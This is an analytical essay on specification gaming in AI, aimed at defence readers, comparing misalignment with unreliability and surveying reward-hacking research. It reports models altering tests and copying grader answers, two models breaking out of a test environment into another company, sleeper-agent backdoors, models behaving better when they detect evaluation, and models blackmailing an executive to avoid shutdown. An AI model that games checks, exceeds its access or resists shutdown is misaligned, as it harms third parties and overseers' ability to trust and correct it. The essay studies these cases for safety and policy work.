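Arnold and Toner invented a specification-gaming story about a company called ChipCorp, which installs Optimizr, software that uses reinforcement learning to run a computer-chip factory. Managers give Optimizr broad goals rather than telling it which belt to speed up, and it runs thousands of simulations a minute to find the best way to meet them. Soon after they switch it on, it sends strange instructions to the factory's six lithography machines, which cost more than $100 million each. The instructions trigger an unknown mechanical flaw, the machines overheat, and the company goes bankrupt. Investigators find that a manager had told Optimizr to "minimize unplanned outages on the packaging line this quarter". Disabling the lithography machines met that goal, because a packaging line with no chips to package would never start and so could not break down.

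No single real event supports the story's combination of goal and wreckage. The goal comes from Tom Murphy's game-playing program, which paused Tetris forever when it was about to lose, and the wreckage comes from the attack on the German steel mill.

The Optimizr story also has a weak point, because the system could have kept the packaging line idle by halting production, which would have lost the company a few hours before a manager noticed. To choose overheating, it would have needed a simulation that predicted the damage, even though no engineer knew of the flaw. The factory's plans might have implied the flaw, and the tic-tac-toe program did exploit a fault that its opponents' programmers had missed. Halting production was still the more likely outcome, though it makes a less dramatic story.

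### Which cases should reach the top

In CSET's December 2021 brief on specification, Rudner and Toner tell the boat and tic-tac-toe stories and then largely set them aside. They argue that the simplest specification problems "usually become obvious well before the system is deployed", and that catching them is a job for engineers and "less relevant for high-level decision-makers". They think decision-makers should instead worry about subtle problems that appear only after a long time or at large scale.

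Rudner and Toner's main example is social media. Platforms trained their systems to maximise engagement, and the systems learned that disinformation and extremist material engage some users very well. Their other example is an Amazon tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars. It learned from the résumés of people the company had already hired, most of them men, and marked down applications containing the word "women's". This example supports their argument less well, because Amazon's own engineers found the fault after several months, and Rudner and Toner say it is unclear how far the company used the tool.

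Rudner and Toner had good reasons for their ranking in 2021. Most known cases of gaming came from laboratories, including the roughly 60 that Krakovna and colleagues had gathered. Most machine learning in use did narrow jobs, such as recommending products or detecting card fraud, often alongside fixed rules that blocked unwanted behaviour. Rudner and Toner also limited their claim to the time of writing, and expected specification problems to "begin to bite" as systems took on more complex work.

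There were also reasons for doubt at the time. Collections of anecdotes contain only the cases that somebody noticed. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for stories of surprise and chose 32 from 90 submissions, so the collection cannot show how often a program games its objective without anyone finding out. The simulated hand was a simple case, yet it looked like success to the people judging it. Krakovna and colleagues had already answered the argument that exploiting a bug in a simulator is irrelevant to the real world. They argued that the agent exploits a false assumption its designers made about its surroundings, and that the designers of a real traffic system might likewise assume its software has no security holes. Toner had been less confident in July, when she and Arnold wrote that "hopefully" testing would catch most such failures.

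Later events have undermined the ranking. CNAS reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, occasionally changed the tests on a coding task so that it seemed to have succeeded, even when instructed not to. This behaviour is as simple as anything the boat did, and it persisted in a released product. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* that in July 2026 two OpenAI models under test escaped their secure environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on an evaluation. Engineers found this case during testing, as Rudner and Toner expected, but only after it had harmed another company. Testing also gives less information when the system cheats. Fortune (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR could not confidently measure the abilities of one of the two models because the model tried to cheat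 so often.

Slow problems are no less important, but this removes the reason for officials to dismiss simple ones. The brief's practical advice has held up better. It recommends that policymakers ask, for any proposed use, what objective has been specified and what perverse behaviour optimising it could encourage. An official who asked the designers of Hamilton's imaginary drone the second question would have found the flaw without a simulation.

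### What a one-sentence version does to a reader

The table sorts the stories by whether they happened and by where the fault lay.

| Story | Did it happen? | Was the objective at fault? | Would the score have revealed the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | Yes, in a video game | Yes | No |
| Hand | Yes, in a simulation | Yes, because it came from raters who could not judge depth | No |
| Tic-tac-toe | Yes, in a class tournament | Yes, if the aim was to find the best player | No |
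| Coin | Yes, in a video game | No | Yes, once the coin moved |
| Eurisko's fleet | Yes, in a tabletop game | Only as a guide to real fleets | No |
| Tanks | Probably not | No | Yes, on new photographs |
| Drone | No | Yes | No |
| Chip factory | No | Yes | No |

Someone who hears the boat story understands within a minute that a machine can do exactly what its score rewards and still fail, which no definition of reliability conveys. The stories are much worse at conveying how likely this is in a weapon. The real cases come from games and simulations, and the two in which an army or air force trains the system are a legend and a thought experiment. A sceptical officer could reasonably conclude that specification gaming is a laboratory curiosity and that its military examples are fiction.

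Short retellings also encourage hindsight bias. Lehman and colleagues warn that people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know the outcome, so someone who reads one sentence about the boat may conclude that OpenAI only needed better designers.

The drone story may have done particular harm, because the public denial gave people a reason to dismiss the argument along with the anecdote. When the Hugging Face break-in happened three years later, Willison (2026) still compared it to science fiction in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*.

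There is some evidence that language models are more likely to misbehave if the text they learn from includes stories about misbehaving AI. CNAS suggests that the popular image of military AI turning on its operators could therefore make the models that armed forces use riskier. It also notes that researchers have done little work on whether military settings change how models behave. News sites around the world repeated Hamilton's drone story, so it is presumably now part of the text that language models learn from.

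## Specification as commander's intent

Armed forces have long known that an order rarely contains everything the person giving it wants. They handle this with commander's intent, a statement of what an operation should achieve, which lets subordinates change the plan when circumstances change. Part of the intent usually goes unstated. *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command* (Freestone, 2026), an Australian Army paper, gives the example of avoiding casualties, which soldiers know to do without an order. The paper also cites the charge of the Light Brigade in the Crimean War, a disaster that followed from a vague order.

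### Defending a claim without starting a war

In their 2021 paper for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre used commander's intent to explain how a machine that works properly can still make a crisis worse. In their example, leaders might tell forces in a disputed area, "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war." If a foreign patrol boat crosses the line, a captain with this guidance might follow it, radio it, and try to work out whether its crew is lost or testing her resolve.

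Horowitz and Scharre wrote that even the most advanced AI systems of the time could not understand guidance this broad. Somebody would have to turn it into specific rules beforehand, and no commander can foresee every situation that forces in a contested area might meet. The machine would follow its rules even where they no longer made sense. A government that deploys such systems in a crisis therefore limits its own options. A human officer can disregard guidance that no longer seems to apply, which Horowitz and Scharre counted as an advantage in controlling escalation.

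DeepMind's safety team would have called the guidance the ideal specification and the rules the design specification. The military account adds that a commander's wishes can change during a crisis, after the designers have finished. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) distinguishes command, which means setting the intent and initial conditions, from control, which means modifying the conditions as events unfold. A commander whose machine has fixed rules can still set the intent and initial conditions, but has much less ability to modify those conditions later.

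### A tool that ranks targets

The same gap can appear in software that only gives advice. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe tools that combine intelligence from many sources and give analysts a ranked list of targets. They suggest that people who fine-tune such a tool (train a finished model further for a particular job) might accidentally reward it for ranking easily confirmed, low-value targets above high-value ones. They cite no case of this happening.

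An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. A commander wants strikes that do the most to stop an enemy offensive, which is the ideal specification. Her staff can check ten recommendations a day. The developers give the tool one point for each target that analysts confirm within the day, which is the design specification. Command posts are well hidden, so analysts confirm only 30 per cent of them in time, but each is worth 10 units to the commander. Analysts confirm 90 per cent of supply trucks in time, but each is worth only one unit. The example assumes that every confirmed target is struck successfully.

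| Stage of fine-tuning | Command posts in the top ten | Supply trucks in the top ten | Score (targets confirmed) | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 4 | 5.4 | 21.6 |
| Middle | 3 | 7 | 7.2 | 15.3 |
| End | 0 | 10 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

The score rises by two-thirds while the military value falls by more than half. Judging by what the tool puts first, its specification is in effect to find whatever analysts can confirm today.

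The commander would rank targets by q × v, where q is the chance that analysts confirm a target and v is the target's value. This product is 3 for a command post and 0.9 for a truck. The score ranks targets by q alone, so it gives the wrong order whenever a command post is worth more than three trucks.

The tool reports only real enemy trucks and gives their correct locations, whereas the imagined version of Elendil flagged vehicles whether or not there were enemies inside. A test team that measured reliability as the share of recommendations confirmed would see it rise from 54 to 90 per cent.

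### Following a rule and searching for a score

The developers might respond by giving ten points for a confirmed command post and one for a truck. That corrects the ranking if the labels are right. But suppose the tool writes the labels and analysts check only whether an enemy vehicle is at the location. A truck with a radio aerial, labelled as a command post, would then earn 9 points on average, against 3 for a real command post. Training would favour the false label once the tool produced it.

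Horowitz and Scharre's patrol system fails differently, by applying a rule too literally. The gap in the rule does harm only when events expose it, for example when a fishing boat with a dead engine drifts across the line. Training the ranking tool means searching for whatever scores well, so it tends to find gaps. If one plan in 1,000 scores highest because of a scoring mistake, a system that picks plans at random will choose it once in 1,000 tries on average, while a system that compares all of them will choose it every time. The danger therefore grows as systems get better at searching.

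The language of command describes the patrol system well. An officer who thinks in terms of intent will ask which situations the rules failed to cover, and will keep a person nearby to handle them. That question would not reveal the ranking tool's flaw, because the tool operates in ordinary conditions that its designers anticipated. It is more useful to ask which unwanted behaviour would earn points, as CSET's specification brief advised policymakers to do.

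Language models produce close parallels. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight tests in which a model can score well by doing something unintended. In one, a customer-service model is told to end every conversation with a link where the customer can rate it, and the test measures whether the model leaves out the link more often with hostile customers. Choosing satisfied customers to rate it is much like choosing trucks. Every leading model they tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and the training raised the rate of gaming by 32 to 170 per cent.

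### How safety engineers handle an implicit specification

*Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022), a Naval Postgraduate School report for naval aviation, approaches the problem from software safety. Engineers verify a conventional program against its specification and separately validate the specification against what people want. A machine-learning system's specification of behaviour is "implicit or inductively defined", so Kroll and Berzins ask what an engineer should verify the system against. They cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, their first reference, on the unintended behaviour of complex models.

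The ranking tool would pass verification against its objective, since it maximises confirmed targets. It would fail validation, which Kroll and Berzins treat largely as a question of measurement, or whether a number represents what it stands for. They give the example of a system meant to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit. One model learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk. Asthma actually raises it, but the hospitals that supplied the data admitted asthma patients immediately, some directly to critical care, so they did better. The model predicted outcomes under existing care, but doctors needed to know what would happen if they sent a patient home.

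Kroll and Berzins write that engineers can define a set of safe actions for a reinforcement learning system and add a monitor that intercepts anything outside it. For whole systems, they recommend fault detection and backups that take over when the AI component fails. These safeguards suit hazards that people can identify in advance. A monitor could block a recommendation to strike a vehicle beside a hospital, but it would allow every recommendation to strike a supply truck, because each truck is a legitimate target and the fault lies in the list of targets as a whole.

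Their advice to break results down by subgroup would work better here. A count by type of target would show command posts disappearing from the list, but only if somebody knew that command posts mattered.

Kroll and Berzins also warn that if technicians follow a system's advice on engine repairs, their records will make the advice look right, and nobody will learn whether other repairs would have been quicker. They suggest occasionally trying an option that seems worse, to get new information. This would not help the ranking tool, because trying more command posts would only confirm that they score badly.

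The report's chapter on hazards has headings for generalisation, bias, human factors, security and robustness, but none for a wrong objective. It treats specification problems as validation problems, spread across several of these headings. This is a reasonable place for them, though Kroll and Berzins call the validation of AI models poorly studied and list it as future work.

### Language models and broad guidance

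Horowitz and Scharre's statement that no AI system could understand broad guidance is out of date. A language model can explain what "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" requires of a captain and suggest several ways to carry out the order.

There is some evidence that such guidance also affects what models do. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, ran a 14-day wargame among eight invented nations, all played by one small language model. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear use. The average score per nation was 6.37, but it fell by 57 per cent, to 2.76, when a short addition to the prompt told the model to think first about de-escalation. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature.

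Their experiment tested only half of the 2021 guidance. They did not measure whether the nations achieved their objectives, so a nation that gave up all its claims would have scored very well. Another of their prompts, much closer to what Horowitz and Scharre had in mind, asked the model to balance its objectives against the risk of provoking an adversary. That prompt cut the average by only 28 per cent, while reducing the randomness of the model's output almost to zero, with no added guidance, cut it by 48 per cent.

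A commander also needs the same guidance to produce similar decisions each time. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changed what models decided. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three leading models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won 75 per cent of those with one. Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a deadline and a third of those with one. Some change is sensible when time is short, and the models were acting as national leaders, with no commander to obey. But deadlines are common in real crises, and an officer could not safely assume that a model tested without one would behave the same way with one.

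Part of the problem has moved from writing rules to interpreting them. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) points out that even when programmers write explicit instructions for when an AI agent must consult a person, a language model may have to interpret them. That interpretation becomes part of the design, although nobody wrote it and it is hard to inspect. Freestone argues that natural language is too ambiguous to ever be a safe command language for machines, and recommends against using such systems for high-stakes tasks. Freestone probably gives ambiguity too much weight, since people also receive orders in ordinary language and language models easily resolve many everyday ambiguities. Missing context is a more serious problem, because a model may not know, for example, that two governments agreed by telephone the night before to ignore stray boats.

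Better interpretation does even less to prevent gaming. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) contrasts the agent in the CoastRunners boat race, which could not know what its designers intended, with modern models that can describe that intention accurately. METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program. Instead, o3 wrote code that found the answer the scoring software had already calculated, and disabled part of the timing. When METR asked whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" all ten times. On another task, instructions not to cheat made almost no difference.

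Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that explicit instructions worked better in their tests, where they substantially reduced gaming but did not eliminate it. Both groups used artificial tasks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes from two other studies that models can clearly game their objectives, and that the main uncertainty is whether they would do so under natural conditions. That uncertainty is a reason to test military tools in realistic settings, but it does not justify assuming that a model that understands an order will carry it out as intended.

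Freestone recommends back-briefing, in which a subordinate restates an order in his own words before acting, as a check on misunderstanding by AI systems, but concedes that it cannot ensure the right action follows. A model like o3 could presumably restate an order perfectly and then game it. METR's question was more useful because it concerned the plan, not the order, though on some tasks o3 reliably replied that its cheating was what the user wanted. An officer could similarly ask the ranking tool whether a list of ten supply trucks is what the commander had in mind.

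## When more capable systems fail worse

A test engineer who followed the ranking tool through its fine-tuning would have seen the number of unconfirmed recommendations fall steadily. Defence programmes expect failures to become rarer in this way as developers work on a system. Anyone who treats misalignment as a reliability problem applies that expectation to machine learning.

### The reliability-growth curve

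Developers test a new vehicle or weapon, record each failure, repair the cause and carry on testing. Testers often describe the result with a power law, which engineers call the Crow-AMSAA model after the statistician Larry Crow and the US Army agency where he developed it:

N(t) = λt^β

N(t) is the expected number of failures in the first t hours. λ sets the scale, and β determines whether failures become rarer or more frequent. The failure rate at hour t is the slope of N(t), λβt^(β−1). The table uses λ = 2 and β = 0.5.

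| Hours of testing | Failures so far | Failures per hour at that point | Average hours between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 400 | 40 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 1,600 | 80 | 0.025 | 40 |

A manager who has reached hour 400 and needs 40 hours between failures can therefore plan for another 1,200 hours of testing. The formula does not guarantee improvement. Testers estimate β from the record, and it may be above 1 if a programme repairs its system badly. The plan assumes that testers recognise each failure when it happens and that "failure" means the same thing throughout testing.

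The first assumption doesn't hold for the ranking tool. Nobody logs a failure when it recommends a supply truck instead of a command post, because the truck is there. The curve also describes a single design that engineers repair over time. A machine-learning system can become more capable through longer training on the same score, a larger model, or a new generation trained differently, and the evidence on misalignment differs for each.

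### Nine flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran one of the first systematic tests of what happens when an agent with a flawed reward becomes more capable. They used simulations of motorway traffic, a city's response to COVID and insulin treatment for diabetes, along with the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards, each standing in for a "true" reward that they could calculate but did not use in training. In each simulation they trained agents of different sizes, the largest having between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, and scored each agent on both the proxy and the true reward.

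Larger agents generally earned more proxy reward. In five of the nine cases they earned less true reward, and in four of those five the drop came suddenly at a particular size.

In one traffic simulation, the aim was to shorten commutes, but the proxy reward was average speed. Small agents steered their car from the slip road onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger agents stopped the car on the slip road and left it there, which can raise the average speed. For example, suppose 21 cars would travel at 80 km/h if the last one merged. If it stays on the slip road, the other 20 travel at 90 km/h and the average over all 21 rises to about 86 km/h, even though the stopped car never finishes its commute.

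To check whether these proxies were simply bad, Pan and colleagues measured how closely each one tracked the true reward over 30 runs. The correlation was positive in most cases, including cases where the larger agents did worse, and clearly negative in only one. Amodei and colleagues had illustrated the same pattern with the robot rewarded for using bleach.

Their results are weaker evidence than the count of five suggests, because some cases depend on which reward one accepts as the true one. The larger insulin agents reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. They count as misaligned only because the true reward was the patient's costs, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. At those prices, extra insulin pays for itself only if it prevents at least one visit for every 4,200 or so units, and many patients would gladly pay more than $1,350 to avoid a visit.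 The case of the car parked on a slip road is stronger evidence, because nobody wants that outcome.

In four of the nine cases, larger agents did no worse. When the researchers rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger agents flew better, lasted longer and earned more of the game's own points. In another of the four, the penalty for jerky movement was too light, and longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

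Results from smaller versions gave little warning of the sudden drops, which is a problem for anyone planning with a growth curve. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller agent that people had judged acceptable. Every detector did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one task.

### Where the true reward peaks

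Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can optimise against a flawed score before it stops helping. They studied reward models, which learn to score answers from people's choices, as in the simulated robot experiments. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained much smaller reward models on those labels to imitate it. They optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and used the large one to check the results.

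In the simpler of their two methods, best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the imitation picks its favourite. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing among 1,000 answers gives d ≈ 2.4. The true reward followed the formula

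R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α is the early gain from optimising, and β is how quickly the imitation's flaws reduce that gain (a different β from the one in the growth curve). With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the slope is 1 − 0.2d, so the true reward peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and falls to zero at d = 10. Zero is the model's reward before any optimisation, so beyond d = 10 the developers would have done better not to optimise it.

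Those coefficients are only an illustration. With them, the peak would come when choosing among about 200 billion answers. If β were 0.25, it would come at d = 2, or about 150 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted results well for up to 60,000.

This result holds only for best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found R(d) = d(α − β log d), which, with the same coefficients and natural logarithms, would not peak until d was about 8,100. They warn against comparing distances between the methods, because reinforcement learning covers far more distance for the same improvement. The two methods looked much more alike when measured against the imitation's score.

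Their analysis of noise helps to separate misalignment from unreliability. Suppose the flawed score is the true reward plus independent random error, both with normal distributions. Each point gained on the score then brings, on average,

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error))

points of true reward. If the variances are equal, half of every gain is real. Such a score exaggerates progress, but more optimisation still helps, much as more testing helps an unreliable machine. Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall, which this kind of error cannot produce. Either the errors had a different distribution or the score was wrong in some more systematic way.

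Model size mattered less in Gao and colleagues' experiments than Pan and colleagues' results would suggest. A language model with six billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but the gap between its score and its true reward was almost the same, and its true reward peaked after nearly the same amount of optimisation. One plausible reason for the difference between the two studies is that Gao and colleagues compared models at equal amounts of optimisation, whereas a larger agent in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation could find strategies that a smaller one never reached. Improving the measure, with a larger reward model or more labelled comparisons, did raise the true reward.

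Later work broadly supports this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits a family of methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model, although it used GPT-4 as the judge. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as an answer's length. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight openly available reward models on pairs in which one answer exploited a known weakness. On average, the models scored the honest answer higher in 68 to 84 per cent of pairs, but one did so only 21 per cent of the time when expressions of doubt had been removed from the other answer. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, did worse on most kinds of attack than several models less than half its size.

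### Three arguments in *Off Target*

CNAS brought this research to defence readers in March 2026. *Off Target* gives three reasons for separating misalignment from unreliability.

Improving a misaligned system can make its results worse. If a targeting system has learned to target the wrong things, greater capability may only help it find more of them. An unreliable system, by contrast, improves as it becomes more capable. The traffic simulation and the ranking tool both fit this argument, as long as their objectives stay wrong. But developers of a new model often change the training as well as the size, and may correct the objective when they do.

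CNAS also argues that testing can miss misalignment, because a wrong objective may produce the right behaviour under test conditions, as it did for the agent that ran right, towards the coin. On a growth curve, such a system would appear to have no failures to fix. CNAS cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers deliberately trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until they met a particular trigger. These models passed standard safety evaluations and kept the hidden behaviour through further safety training. The experiment shows that such a fault can survive testing and training, but not how often ordinary training produces one, because the researchers put it there. Testing can also miss conventional faults, such as the Patriot's drifting clock, which nobody would have noticed in a test of an hour or two.

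The last argument is that errors from misalignment are more likely to compound, because a misaligned system keeps working towards the same wrong goal. If a logistics program makes 100 decisions, each wrong by one unit in a random direction, the errors largely cancel and typically total about 10 units. If every error is in the same direction, the total is 100 units.

This differs from random error, but it doesn't distinguish misalignment from unreliability, since the error in the Patriot's clock also grew in only one direction. Misalignment is more distinctive if the system also resists correction, which CNAS considers more likely. The evidence for that comes mostly from contrived experiments, and CNAS acknowledges that misbehaviour has so far been more severe in experiments than in normal use.

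Some evidence suggests that cheating persists within a single job. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), language models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with a hidden copy of the solution within reach and a memory that lasted from game to game. Three of the five models tested learned to cheat, often only after several games, and the other two did not cheat in this setting. A model that had cheated once almost always cheated again, possibly because it remembered where the solution was. If so, clearing its memory or moving the file would easily stop the cheating.

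### How often leading models cheat

Simulated cars and reward models are very different from the systems armed forces now buy. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading language models on multi-step office and engineering tasks that had an honest solution but also allowed a shortcut. Given the task of searching a large service log for certain records, OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers that belonged to the grading software and copied them. A DeepSeek model that had to train a predictor and report its accuracy found that the checking program never opened the predictor, so it submitted an empty file with invented results.

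The table gives results for seven of the models. The hard versions had the same shortcuts but took more work to complete honestly.

| Model | Standard tasks completed | Cheating on standard tasks | Cheating on hard versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
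| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Ability alone does not explain these rates. The two most successful models were almost equally good at the tasks, yet one never cheated on the standard versions and the other cheated in about one run in eight. Training explains more of the difference. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and the same initial training on text, but R1-Zero then went through far more reinforcement learning, and it cheated more than 20 times as often. Thaman cautions that other parts of their later training also differed. The comparison agrees with the increases Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found when they compared models before and after reinforcement learning.

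All 13 models cheated more on the hard versions, including the two that had not cheated at all. Thaman attributes this to shortcuts becoming attractive when honest work is much longer than cheating. If so, a stronger model should cheat less on a given task because it finds the honest solution more easily, but people then give it harder tasks, which should increase cheating. An army that replaced its staff software with a better model might see less cheating if it asked for the same work, but more if it also asked the model to plan whole operations.

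The pattern depends on how difficult it is to cheat. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models in a setting where they could cheat, then tested them on programming problems. The models still cheated on harder problems but less often, probably because cheating successfully was harder there too. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) removed the shortcuts from a set of difficult software repairs, and nearly every model still looked for the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest repairs. Gui considers this a habit learned in training environments that leaked their answers, not a sign of intelligence.

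Closing the shortcuts is an ordinary engineering fix. In Thaman's tests, protecting the grading files and checking each step cut the average cheating rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, with no significant loss of completed tasks. A programme that found and closed such loopholes one by one would produce something like a reliability-growth curve, at least for the loopholes its testers knew about.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of this work, warns against pooling rates from different tests and does not infer any general effect of scale from them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 illustrates the difficulty, with a clean record on Thaman's standard tasks despite the altered coding tests that CNAS reported.

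### Cheating that spreads

Closing a loophole in a grading program may not undo the effects of a model having learned to exploit it. Several studies suggest that learning to cheat can change a model's behaviour in unrelated situations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour that appears after training on something narrow. According to Thaman's summary of the research, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code without mentioning it, and the models then misbehaved on prompts unrelated to code. Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models on harmless, low-stakes cheating and in some cases also saw unrelated harmful behaviour.

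Anthropic's November 2025 study is closer to how companies build models, because it used reinforcement learning on the kind of coding tasks used for commercial models. Models that learned to cheat on these tasks also showed deception, sabotage and cooperation with malicious users in some tests. After standard safety training, they behaved well on prompts resembling that training but remained misaligned on other tasks. According to CNAS, models that were told during training that cheating was acceptable still cheated but did not misbehave more generally, perhaps because they had not learned to see themselves as breaking rules. The cheating itself could then be addressed through instructions when the model was put to use.

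This spread does not fit well with the growth curve, which is based on the idea that each repair removes one fault. In these experiments, a minor fault in how code was graded led to several other faults that no code test would reveal. However, the misbehaviour appeared only under some conditions, and the researchers had allowed or encouraged the cheating to study it.

Good behaviour can spread as well. In a June 2025 Anthropic experiment, leading models could read the emails of a fictional company that planned to shut them down, and they regularly blackmailed an executive to prevent it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train such behaviour out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. It misbehaved in 22 per cent of runs, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes.

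They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained why the AI declined, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. They then trained it instead on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. These conversations worked about as well as the best test-like data with one twenty-eighth as much text. Training on them also improved the model's results on a broader audit of its behaviour, which training on test-like cases did not.

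A growth curve based on the blackmail tests would have shown excellent progress under either method. Only the separate audit showed that one method had mostly improved behavior on those tests rather than in general. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that alignment training can carry over to new situations if it teaches the reasons behind good conduct.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read documents about their intended values before receiving identical alignment training. Models that had read different documents ended up with different values. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of a similar method tended to disappear after training in reasoning, but Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of their own method persisted through reinforcement learning. The two teams used different models, documents and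 tests, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

### Newer models, lower rates

Newer models have not always cheated more than older ones. CNAS notes that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both released in early 2025, cheated markedly more than earlier models, but that later models from the same companies were more capable and misbehaved less. It describes developers' progress as fitful.

The most recent comparison supports the optimistic part of that account. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives figures from the tracker. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, had the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5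 cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The tracker gives 8.0 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released in November.

The strongest models are at the bottom of this list, so capability alone does not drive cheating. The differences between companies are much larger than capability could explain, and they presumably reflect choices about training.

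Tests may understate how often some models misbehave. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) put Claude models in an environment that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, going from 57 to 53 per cent. Peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers one environment, but even Fable 5.2's higher rate is well below Fable 5.1's. The improvement therefore seems real, though perhaps smaller than some tests suggest.

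### How often and how badly

A system that cheats less often can still do more harm. Suppose an older system games its objective in 12 of every 100 tasks and does one unit of damage each time. Its successor does so in only one of every 100, but its operators have given it access to live networks, and that one case does 50 units of damage. The failure rate has fallen by more than 90 per cent, while the expected harm has roughly quadrupled. Models were cheating on a test both when o3 copied the answer file and in the Hugging Face break-in, but the break-in also harmed another company.

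Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued the month before, relies partly on limits to what the models can do, and one of its main claims is that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists as a limitation the possibility that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale", as Pan and colleagues had seen in their much simpler agents.

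Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

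If they are right, this kind of safety is the opposite of reliability growth, in which hours of testing and repair make a radar lastingly safer. A system that is safe because it cannot do much becomes less safe each time its developers make it more capable, unless their safeguards and alignment training improve at least as fast.

The judgement is also less reassuring for an armed force than for a software company. METR was considering whether a model could cause a catastrophe through its own abilities, for example by evading its developers' monitoring. A weapon can do great harm without such abilities because it already carries a warhead. A fairly simple targeting program, if misaligned, could kill people well before a general-purpose model became dangerous in METR's sense.

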